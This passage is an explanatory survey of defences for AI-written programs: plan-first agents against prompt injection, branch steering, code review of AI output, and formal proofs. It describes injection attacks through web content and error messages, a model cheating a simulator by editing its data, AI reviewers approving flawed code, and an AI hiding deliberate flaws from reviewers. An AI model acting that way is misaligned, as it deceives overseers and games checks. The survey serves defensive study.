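| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |
| Acting agent with the same functions and a browser | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Acting agent with only a browser | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |

Baya's lead in completed tasks over the better of the acting agents depends heavily on the model. It was 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The attack figures come from WASP, a security benchmark, and cover 84 attacks on GitLab and a forum. They count every attack that moved the agent towards the attacker's goal, even if the agent never reached it. By that count, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the website functions resisted every attack, while 52.8% of the forum attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash with the same functions. Attackers fully achieved their goal against only one combination of agent, model and site, in 5.6% of attempts.

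It would be risky for a developer with a strong model to conclude that an acting agent is safe enough, because a model that resists these 84 attacks may still fail against a new one. Baya's zero is more convincing because no model saw any content from the website in 616 of 627 runs, and in the other 11 the model that saw it had no tools.

This protection made Baya slower and, in some tests, reduced the share of tasks it completed. When Chow and colleagues ran the forum attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 61.1% of the users' own tasks, compared with 91.7% and 100% for the agents that acted directly. Most of the delay comes from writing and testing code. An earlier version of Baya, which produced a structured list of function calls instead, took only 82 seconds per task. But with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed an average of 66.9% of the tasks across the four sites, compared with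 82.4% for the code version.

Agents that act directly can also get this protection. Untrusted Content Masking provides it by hiding the untrusted parts of each page from the agent's main model. This design also stopped every attack on GitLab, but it completed 75.3% of the ordinary GitLab tasks, while Baya completed 92.9% with the same main model. It was slower than Baya too, taking 469 seconds per task.

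### Steering a choice that the program allows

Many desktop applications have no suitable functions for a program to call, so it has to click on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote a complete plan before it saw the screen, with branches for whatever might appear there. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models with five attempts per task, and 28% with one attempt.

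All those branches give an attacker more ways to influence what the program does. The program might check for a cookie notice and click to dismiss it. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the model that reads the screen may mistake it for one, and the program will click on the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested two extra checks, one that compared the screenshot with the page's code and one that asked a second model, and attacks got past both. Security rules like CaMeL's are hard to apply here because a click can do almost anything, depending on what is under it.

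Programs with well-defined functions have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Piet and colleagues imagine a program that approves a software change if a model judges it valid. Whoever submits the change can include text that misleads the model. The program can only approve changes, but an attacker who triggers an approval can get harmful code into the software. The damage an attacker can do therefore depends on the most dangerous action the data can trigger.

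### Repairing a program after it fails

An AI that repairs a program needs to know what went wrong, and an attacker may be able to influence what it is told. Baya's protection relies on error messages never containing text from the site's users. Chow and colleagues don't try to defend against attacks through functions that break this rule. Websites often repeat part of a request in their error messages, so anyone who builds functions for a real site would have to check carefully that the error messages contain no user text.

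Even a bare error code carries some information. If hostile data can trigger any of 16 codes and the AI makes three repairs, the attacker can choose among 16³, or 4,096, sequences of errors. Those 12 bits might influence which repairs the AI tries, but they are too few to encode a written instruction.

In CaMeL, the loop that retries failed programs runs outside the part that tracks labels. Garby and colleagues point out that whether a rule blocks a program can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. Randori avoids this by testing and repairing the program on an artificial bank account, and runs it on the real account only once it works.

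A developer could also undo the protection by letting an agent that acts directly take over whenever a program fails. An attacker would then only have to make the program fail. Piet and colleagues propose safer options, such as stopping and reporting the error, or rebuilding the program from an error code and the user's answers to questions. If an agent does take over, they suggest first asking the user and reducing the agent's permissions, for example by letting it read but not change anything.

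### "Do what my boss's email says"

Some tasks can't be settled by a program in advance. Chow and colleagues give the example of opening the inbox, finding the email from the boss, and doing whatever it says. The task is to follow the email's instructions, so the AI can't protect itself by treating the email as mere data. *Learning to Inject* (2026) criticizes designs such as CaMeL more broadly for sacrificing the flexibility that makes agents useful.

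The AI could show the email to the user, who would decide what to do and make a new request. The instructions would then come from the user again, but the user would lose much of the convenience. Alternatively, the user could approve a short list of actions in advance, such as adding meetings to the calendar and replying to the boss. A forged email could then trigger only those actions, though it could still fill the calendar with fake meetings.

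The user's request can also contain an injection. If someone pastes text from a website into the request, the planning model reads that text before it writes the program, so an attacker who planted instructions in the text may influence every line. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that planning first does not protect against this.

### Protection without a reader

Baya protects against hijacking by fixing the program in advance and limiting the build stage. This protection doesn't depend on anyone reading the program, so it works just as well for a user who can't read code or is too tired to check.

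But fixing the program in advance doesn't help if the program is harmful to begin with. Chow et al. and Piet et al. assume that the model's provider is trustworthy, and defend only against outsiders who plant text. If the AI misunderstands the request or has aims of its own, it might write a program that emails the user's order history to a stranger. The program would then send the email, and no text on the website could add a step to stop it.

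Label checks can block some harmful programs. Garby and colleagues' guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the model that writes the program, as long as the tools check labels correctly and the program doesn't relabel untrusted data. But the checks enforce only the written rules. If the rules allow the user's money to go to a known supplier, a program can still pay that supplier ten times too much.

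## What can people learn by reading the program?

A program that doesn't change can still be harmful, so someone has to check it. A person can usually work out everything a short program can do by reading it. Telling whether it does the right thing is harder, and finding a flaw that its writer has hidden is harder still. AI also now produces code much faster than people can review it.

### Reading a landing program

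A reviewer needs to know which operations a program can carry out, under what conditions it does so, and whether its purpose is right. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, provide a good program to practise on. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write and revise programs that land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. Their best program has 59 lines. In the simplified version that they print, these are the rules for high altitude:

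```
if y > 0.6:
    if vy < -1.0:
        return 2      # fire the main engine
    if angle > 0.05 or w > 0.1:
        return 3      # fire the right engine
    if angle < -0.05 or w < -0.1:
        return 1      # fire the left engine
```

Here `y` is the craft's height, `vy` is its vertical speed (negative when it falls), `angle` is its tilt, and `w` is how fast it is turning.

A reader can list its operations in seconds, because the program can only fire one of three engines or do nothing. In an office program, the reader would look for every call to an outside function, and ordinary software can list those calls automatically.

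The conditions take longer to understand because their order matters. Each `return` ends the decision, so a craft that is both falling fast and tilting will fire its main engine before it straightens up. If the tilt is large, the engine will push the craft sideways. The full program has more rules for unusual cases, which may prevent this. A reader who notices the problem can test for it by starting the simulator with a tilted craft that is falling fast.

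People can't tell whether a program's purpose is right just by reading it. The rules are clearly meant to produce a soft landing near the middle of the pad, but nobody could tell from them that the program succeeds only 70% of the time. The code also can't show what the user wanted, such as what "best" meant in the request for headphones.

A reader can often predict what a program will do. One of the maze programs that Zhang and colleagues print calculates how fast the player should be moving towards the centre of the goal, compares this with the player's actual speed, and accelerates to close the gap. A reader can infer that the program should brake if the player overshoots. The researchers looked at recorded situations in which the player was inside the goal area but moving away from its centre. The program's action opposed the movement in 99.87% of them, compared with 28.64% for the recorded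 actions.

### One review or many approvals

Suppose a job takes ten actions and runs on 250 days a year. A reviewer would have to answer 2,500 prompts a year to approve every action an agent takes, but could approve a program by reading it once, and again whenever it changes.

People who see too many prompts may stop reading them or even turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some people do this because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, consider this approval fatigue a core vulnerability. The Consensus also cites evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically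 but interrupt agents more often, so they haven't simply stopped paying attention.

Even an attentive person may lack the information needed to judge an action, because that information may not be visible in the action itself (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026). Exporting a customer list and sending an email can each be harmless. If a program exports the list and then emails it to an outsider, a reader can see both steps together.

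This advantage disappears if nobody opens the program. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever that file contains.

Deciding in advance also doesn't guarantee a better decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

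The group with rules did worst, with about 60% of the excessive actions going through, compared with about 46% when a model reviewed them and 40% when people approved each one. This was mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then usually said yes when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group.

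Yan tested rules rather than programs. A program makes the user decide more, because approving it settles every action it contains. But a cautious user could ask the AI to add a confirmation before each important step, which would bring the prompts back. People who had to answer only 18 prompts still approved 40% of the excessive actions, which is also worrying. Fatigue probably doesn't explain all of those approvals, and people who misjudge single actions may misjudge a program too.

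One review is better than thousands of prompts only if the reviewer actually reads the program. Phone apps are an older example of approving something once and then running it many times. They used to show a list of permissions at installation, and research from 2012 found that few users paid attention to the list or understood it.

### Do better programs have to be harder to read?

A program can improve without becoming longer and more tangled, so people may be able to read some strong programs as well as weak ones. Stockfish is the best example, because its code stayed about the same length as it improved.

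Guo and colleagues report something similar, but their evidence is shaky. They write that a longer search raised the success rate from 40% to 70% and cut the code from 80 lines to 59. However, a table in the same paper lists the programs from the shorter search at only 30 to 50 lines, which would make the better program the longer one. The comparison with a neural network is uncertain too. The network landed successfully 60% of the time and had a higher average score. The researchers scored each program on only ten landings, so the difference between 60% and 70% is a single landing.

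By contrast, the office programs by Trooskens and colleagues have a complexity score about three times as high as that of human code. Trooskens and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to write long lists of alternative cases. The score starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each decision in the code, so it is a rough guide to how hard the code is to read. A program that compares a request with 23 named cases scores 24, but a reader can check the cases one at a time. A program with seven separate yes-or-no decisions in a row scores only 8, although the decisions can combine in 128 ways. The office programs may therefore be easier to review than their score suggests.

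Short code can also be hard to understand, as with the programs in the study by Zhang and colleagues that choose a robot's actions from recordings. The one for a simulated running robot uses kernel regression, a statistical method:

action(*o*) = Σ *α_i* *k*(*o*, *o_i*)

Here *o* is what the robot observes now, *o_i* is a recorded moment, *k* measures how similar the two are, and *α_i* is a weight the method calculates from the recordings. The formula fits on one line, but the robot's behaviour depends on 10,000 recorded moments and their weights. The program scored 41.0, about the same as the recorded runs it learned from.

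A careful reader can find assumptions that a high score can't reveal, even in clear rules. The StarCraft program in the same study has an odd condition. It retreats from nearby enemies only if `size == 136`, where `size` is the number of values that a unit observes on that map. On a map with a different number, the retreat rule would never apply. Another program, which finds its way through four rooms, assumes that every inner wall has exactly one doorway. This is true in that game, and it helps the program reach the goal in 28.4 steps on average instead of 34.4.

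### How much do people read?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of those developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

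| | Before | April 2026 |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 100) | 100 | 310 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

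Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature shortly after merging AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that merged pull requests from AI agents introduced bugs less often than those from humans, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of the periods it compared. These results are reassuring about common bugs, which users tend to notice, but they are much weaker evidence about rare or hidden flaws, which may cause no trouble for years. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects.

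The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so other companies may have changed less. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) looked at 33,596 AI-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects. No one, human or AI, reviewed 61% of them, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

Those figures overstate how neglected AI-written code is. In projects that had pull requests from both people and AI, humans took part in reviewing 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. But 26% of people's comments on AI-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with 2% on human-written code. The other comments include short ones like "looks good to me", so a record of human review doesn't prove that anyone read the code closely.

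A company that builds tools for repeated jobs may have fewer programs to review than these projects did. But it would still have to set aside time to review them, since reviewers in both studies often approved code with little or no comment.

### How many faults do reviewers find?

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues used eye tracking to study how people read code they believe an AI wrote. Thirty-two software practitioners each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated.

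Reviewers spent up to 60% longer looking at complex passages when those passages had the label. However, their eyes jumped about the same distance across the code, which the researchers take to mean that the reviewers read no more thoroughly. The files contained deliberate faults, but the study didn't count how many of them the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

The label included the request that the AI had supposedly received, and 14 of the 32 reviewers used the request to understand the code or to check whether the code fulfilled it. Anyone who asks a person to approve a program should therefore show them the original request next to it.

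Other evidence suggests that finding faults is a fairly small part of code review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft in which only 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. People's confidence is also a poor guide to whether code is secure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure.

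AI reviewers don't get tired, but they can miss bugs that take knowledge of a particular field to recognise. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, every time. Detection of bugs that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. The test had only five functions in each set, but the pattern is plausible because a reviewer can't spot a broken rule without knowing the rule.

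An AI reviewer can find a bug and approve the code anyway. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's models on code changes that looked right but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong changes, though it had described the defect in 16 of those reviews. People who rely on AI reviewers should therefore read the comments as well as the verdicts.

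### Programs that cheat the simulator

A program may score well because it exploits a flaw in the test. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models write programs for two simulated games in which ten players share resources. In one, players collect apples but also have to clean a river so that more apples grow. Gallego measured the total reward, how equally the players shared it, and how long the resources lasted.

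Gallego found no evidence of cheating when the models were just trying to write good programs. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to look for ways to cheat and found five. The programs changed the simulator's own data instead of following its rules, which raised the reward by up to 59 times. The measures of fairness and sustainability also improved, so checking those scores would have made the cheating programs look even better instead of exposing them.

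Reading the code is a much more promising check here. A program that is supposed to choose moves doesn't need to change the simulator's records, so a line that changes them should stand out. Developers can also give the program a separate copy of the data, so that changing the copy doesn't affect the score.

Some exploits follow the rules, like the robot program that picked up cubes instead of sweeping them. A reader could see this in the code, but would need to know why the developers wanted sweeping to decide whether it mattered. The shortcut would be harmless if they only cared about the cubes, but the program would have failed the test if they wanted a robot that could sweep up broken glass.

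### Honest mistakes and hidden flaws

Nobody in these studies tried to hide a flaw from a human reviewer, but an AI with aims of its own might. Entrants in the Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, have shown that a skilled programmer can make harmful behaviour look like an ordinary bug. To rule out hidden harm completely, a reader would therefore have to rule out every bug that could cause it.

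A reviewer's good record of finding honest mistakes is weaker evidence when the program's writer may have hidden a flaw on purpose. Suppose two reviewers each find 90% of honest mistakes. If they work independently, together they will miss only 1%. But a writer who knows what reviewers tend to overlook can put the flaw exactly there, and then both may miss it.

When reviewers find a serious bug, they usually can't tell from the code whether the AI intended it. They can fix it and then look for a pattern in the AI's other programs. If unintended bugs were equally likely to help or hurt a particular supplier, the chance that ten in a row would help it would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Such a pattern would be a good reason to stop using the AI, even if each bug looked accidental.

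A program's length matters more when it may contain hidden flaws. Every extra line gives the writer another place to hide something and leaves the reader less time for each line. A person might spend a whole day on 59 lines if the program controlled something dangerous. At that pace, 14,000 lines would take about eight months, working every day.

### Writing code that people can check

Developers can make review easier by limiting how the AI writes code. For example, the rules for C programs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory require almost every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a checking tool can work out in advance. They also forbid functions from calling themselves, directly or through other functions, and programs from requesting more memory after their initial setup.

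These rules exclude some good programs, but they make the rest much easier to judge. If a loop runs at most 50 times and makes one payment of up to $100 each time, a reader knows it can't spend more than $5,000. Without a limit on the loop, the reader would have to understand everything that could keep it running. No tool can work out for every program whether it will ever stop, so it makes sense to allow only programs for which the answer is easy to find.

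Other rules limit what each part of a program may do. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gives examples from real projects, such as a ban on starting threads (parallel tasks) in the code that handles storage. An office might similarly allow only one small module to make payments. If a tool enforced that rule, reviewers could spend most of their time on that module.

Small modules also help because people can review one change at a time. In one revision, the AI lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules for the two-legged walker that Zhang and colleagues tested. The robot had fallen over in the earlier run, but with the new rules it walked until time ran out. A reviewer can understand this edit in seconds, but has to run the program to see whether it works. Small edits can also interact, so someone still needs to read the whole program occasionally.

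Tests can catch what readers miss, but the AI that wrote the program shouldn't be the only one writing them. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, AI-written tests often run and pass but are worse at detecting faults than tests by people. Developers can check a set of tests by deliberately adding a mistake to the program and seeing whether any test fails.

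For important programs, a developer can ask a different model, or a person, to write a second version from the same specification without seeing the first. Running both on thousands of inputs shows where their outputs differ. Suppose one version of the headphones program ranks products by average rating, while the other also factors in the number of reviews. They will rank a pair with a single five-star review differently, which shows the user that "best" needs a clearer definition. A flaw that an AI has hidden in one version should show up in the same way, provided that the other version doesn't share it and the inputs trigger it.

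The second version costs more, and it is less independent than it seems. Models may learn from much of the same text, so they can miss the same problems. Both writers also start from the same specification. If it omits a rule that everyone in the office takes for granted, both programs may break that rule and still give the same output for every input.

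## What can a machine-checked proof add, and what does it leave out?

Reviewers get tired, and nobody can test a program on every input. A formal proof covers every permitted input, and a computer can check it. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so a program with a faulty specification can pass. AI has recently become very good at writing proofs about short programs, and getting the specification right is now often the harder part.

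### A specification, a program, a proof and a checker

Suppose someone wants a program that finds the largest number in a list. If the list is *a*_1, …, *a_n* and the result is *r*, the specification has two conditions:

*r* = *a_i* for some *i*, and *a_i* ≤ *r* for every *i*

The result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger. The program starts with the first number and goes through the rest, replacing the number it has kept whenever it finds a larger one.

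A test on [5, 3, 7] shows only that the program works on that list. A proof can cover every list by using an invariant, a statement that stays true however many times a loop repeats. Here the invariant is that after *k* numbers, the program holds the largest of those *k*. This is true after the first number. If it is true after *k* numbers, it is also true after *k* + 1, because the program keeps the larger of the number it holds and the next one. So it is true at the end of a list of any length.

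Finding an invariant can be difficult, but checking the finished proof is mechanical. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle have a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof.

Other tools, such as Dafny and Verus (which checks Rust programs), hand much of the work to a solver called Z3. Z3 looks for a case that would break the specification, and the tool accepts the program if Z3 reports that there is none. This saves the writer effort, but users then have to trust a large and complicated solver. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found errors in five solvers, including Z3, and in three proof checkers.

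Philipp's remedy is to have the solver produce a certificate, a list of small steps that a simple program can check. Suppose *x* and *y* can each be true or false, and a solver reports that these four rules can't all hold:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

The certificate needs only two steps. Rules 1 and 2 require *x* to be true, because if it were false, *y* would have to be both true and false. But if *x* is true, rules 3 and 4 also require *y* to be both true and false. The certificate lists the rules used in each step, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

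AI agents wrote Philipp's checkers and the proofs that the checkers work, including 87,245 lines of Rust. People reviewed only the specifications, not the code or the proofs. Users still have to trust the Isabelle kernel, several compilers and the software that reads the input files.

Even that smaller set of trusted parts can contain mistakes. Independent reviewers rejected one set of definitions four times, although the agents' own checks reported full success each time. In one case, two parts of the system interpreted the same symbol differently, and the system certified a false claim.

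### Deleting two files

In *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), computer scientist Erik Meijer proposes using machine-checked proofs to check the programs that AI writes for everyday jobs. He calls this "generate, verify, then execute".

In his example, a user asks an AI to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The AI can call a function, `delete_file`, that accepts a pattern as well as a name, and it writes the shortest program that will do:

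```
delete_file("*.txt")
```

The obvious specification is that neither file exists after the program has run. A checker would reason as follows:

1. `delete_file` guarantees that every file matching the pattern is gone afterwards.
2. `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` both match `*.txt`.
3. Both files are therefore gone, and the program meets its specification.

The proof is valid, but the user has lost every other text file in the folder.

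Meijer's solution is a frame condition, which specifies what must stay the same. He adds one to the contract for `delete_file`, requiring any file that doesn't match the pattern to stay where it is. But the job's specification also needs a frame condition, requiring every existing file other than `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` to still exist afterward. Otherwise the checker would still accept `*.txt`, because `notes.txt` matches the pattern and nothing in the job's specification protects it.

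With both conditions, the checker rejects the program, because it would fail in any folder that also contains `notes.txt`. A program that deletes the two files by name passes. But the specification covers only whether the other files exist, so if the AI also had a function for editing files, a program could empty `notes.txt` and still pass.

Checking can also stop a program that was harmful from the start. Meijer gives the example of a rule that nothing from a company's inbox may go into an email to an outside address. A tool looks for any route through the program from the inbox to such an email and rejects the program if it finds one, whether the AI added that route by mistake, on an attacker's instructions or for reasons of its own. A company can write this rule once and apply it to every program, whereas the rule about `foo.txt` is useful for only one job.

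### 174 controllers for a steel mill

In a hot rolling mill, a heated slab of steel passes between rollers several times and gets thinner with each pass. Before each pass, a controller chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, write controllers in Python and improve them in a simulator. They then proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers in their collection:

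- The controller never makes the slab thinner than the target.
- It never removes more in one pass than the mill's limit.
- It never asks for a negative reduction.

The proofs cover every input within set ranges, such as target thicknesses from 5 to 15 millimetres. The software translates each controller into formulas and uses the Z3 solver to search for an input that breaks a property. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, so developers could repeat it after every change.

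All 174 passed, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Before each pass through the mill, the simulator gives the controller a list of permitted reductions, which leaves out any that would overshoot the target or exceed the mill's limit. The proofs show that every choice on the list is safe, so the safety comes mainly from the list. The design is still good, because developers can put the most important limits in one small piece of code that constrains every controller.

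The best controller scored 55.5 in the eight scenarios used to develop it, compared with 41.0 for a simple one the researchers wrote by hand. But in 81 test cases, it exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 for the simple one. The proofs didn't rule this out because they cover only what the controller asks for, and force and torque also depend on how the steel responds. The scoring system penalized exceeding these limits but didn't forbid it.

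The best controller also got stuck in some unfamiliar conditions. It had a rule for the last pass, which in simplified form is:

```
if 0 < remaining <= largest_allowed:
    reduction = remaining
```

In one test, the controller had to roll a slab from 100 millimetres down to 2. It reached 5.400015 millimetres, leaving 3.400015 to remove. The simulator only allows reductions in steps of 0.1 millimetres, so the largest allowed was 3.4. The controller missed the condition for its last pass by 0.000015 millimetres and requested a reduction of about 0.5 instead. The simulator does not apply reductions below 1 millimetre, so the slab stayed the same and the controller repeated the request until the test ended. The controller failed to finish 5 of the 42 jobs in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 2 for the hand-written controller.

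A target of 2 millimetres is outside the range that the proofs cover, but the three properties don't rule out getting stuck inside that range either, because a controller that does nothing satisfies all of them. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a progress property that requires the controller to remove at least 1 millimetre whenever at least that much remains and the list permits a 1-millimetre pass.

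The audit software had mistakes of its own. An early version "proved" for 63 controllers, including the best one, that a thicker slab always gets a larger reduction. But under the same settings, the best controller takes 2.0 millimetres off a 7.00-millimetre slab and only 0.7 millimetres off a 7.05-millimetre slab. The software had been using an out-of-date value whenever it reached code it couldn't translate. Another check compared a formula with itself, so all 174 controllers passed. After the researchers corrected this check, the software could prove the property for only 98.

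A more reliable solver wouldn't have helped with either mistake, because the software had given Z3 the wrong question.

### How often can AI write the proof?

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for having an AI write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They contrast it with "vibe coding", in which the AI works from an ordinary description and proves nothing. In September 2025, the success rate ranged from 27% to 82%, depending on the language. More recent results are much higher, but some of them measure an easier job:

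| Language | Program and proof, September 2025 | More recent result |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Lean | 27% | 95.0% of 423 selected tasks, program and proof (May 2026) |
| Verus | 44% | 49 of 50 difficult tasks, proof only (October 2026) |
| Dafny | 82% | 92.7% of tasks, missing proof hints only (June 2026) |

The Lean result comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Leo Yao, 2026). It is the clearest evidence of progress because it uses part of the same benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the 423 tasks with roughly the original method, hardly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved in 2025. It solved 60.3% when it could reason first, search Lean's mathematical library and build on its earlier attempts, with ten model calls per task. With 50 calls, it solved 95.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from better tools and more attempts.

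The June result for Dafny comes from *AxDafny* (2026) and covers programs that already existed. An earlier figure of 96% for this task combines the successes of several models. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model reached about 89%.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report the Verus result in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. They also translated 1,007 Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, the best model had found Verus proofs for only 13.95% of the problems. That model had a single attempt at each, while Opus could revise its proofs up to 40 times, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The researchers work for the company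 that makes the verifier, but Lean's kernel checked every proof, so there is little reason to doubt the result itself.

Most of these programs are short answers to programming puzzles. Larger projects are harder, although *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that several AI agents proved all of 100 selected statements about existing Lean software. Their scores fell to between 88 and 96 under a stricter rule about which assumptions a proof may use. A new project has no existing proofs, and *SeVerus* (2026) finds that agents succeed less often, and at greater cost, when they have fewer of a project's proofs to build on.

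A proved program can also be useless in practice. *AxDafny* reports that 52 programs passed formal verification on a set of medium-difficulty problems, but only 6 of them passed the ordinary tests. Of the rest, 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. Their specifications defined the right answer but didn't limit how long the program could take to find it.

### Trusting 17 million lines that nobody has read

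On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checks and certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

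Mathematicians can trust the proof without reading it because they can read what it proves. In Lean, the hypothesis fits on a few short lines:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) →
  s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is not one of the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is exactly ½. The condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes a point where the function has no ordinary value. A mathematician can confirm in minutes that this is the Riemann hypothesis.

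They also have to check the definitions and any assumptions that the proof uses. Lwin describes a trick with `IsGreatest`, Lean's term for the greatest element of a set. If someone redefines it to mean only that a number belongs to the set, a theorem that uses the term will look the same but be much easier to prove. The kernel would accept the proof because it is valid under the new definition.

People could trust AI-written software in the same way, but they would need a specification as clear as the Riemann hypothesis. For more than a century, mathematicians have agreed on what the hypothesis means, while a company that wants to automate refunds may never have written down all its rules.

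An unread program is more dangerous than an unread proof because it can act. Suppose a company's specification covers only the amount of a refund. A program could calculate every refund correctly and also email the customer list to a stranger. To trust the program without reading it, the company would need a specification that limits all of its effects, or a sandbox that blocks any effects the specification doesn't cover.

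### How often are specifications wrong?

Even experts often get specifications wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, had AI agents examine CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks with human-written Lean specifications. The agents found errors in 80 of the 161, and the benchmark's creators agreed with every finding.

In 15 cases, the writer had put "and" where the rule needed "if … then". For example, someone who means "if the list is empty, then the result is 0" might write "the list is empty and the result is 0". No program can meet that second condition for a list with anything in it.

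A specification that requires too little is more dangerous than an impossible one, which is easier to notice because every attempt at a proof fails. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs for 34 of the tasks with flawed specifications and proved that the programs met those specifications.

AI-written specifications did better in the same study. With some guidance, Claude wrote valid ones for 157 of the 161 tasks (97.5%), although this count relies on the AI's own judgement, which the researchers inspected. Most of the errors in its specifications were missing conditions, as in Meijer's example.

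Other results are less encouraging. On the benchmark that Serbanuta and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code on its first attempt for 92% of problems but a correct specification for only 48%.

A high verification rate can even hide a missing specification. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, rebuilt an earlier system for writing verified programs and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, the part of a specification that describes the result. Dafny had checked, for example, that these programs would eventually stop, but not that their answers were right. The model was following an example in the original system's prompt that also had no postcondition, so this is mainly a warning about how researchers report results.

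Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 229 of 1,545 fully verified programs (15%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 124 of 1,080 (11%) failed on another. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although some failures may have come from the translation into Rust or the tests.

Developers can test a specification by giving it wrong answers. Suppose the specification for a program that finds the largest number in a list requires only that the result be at least 0. It would accept 0 as the answer for [5, 3, 7], so the specification is incomplete. Vempaty and colleagues applied a stricter set of checks, including this kind of test, to 1,316 programs that had already passed both verification and the hidden tests. Only 535 (41%) passed, so even a program that gives the right answers can have a poor specification.

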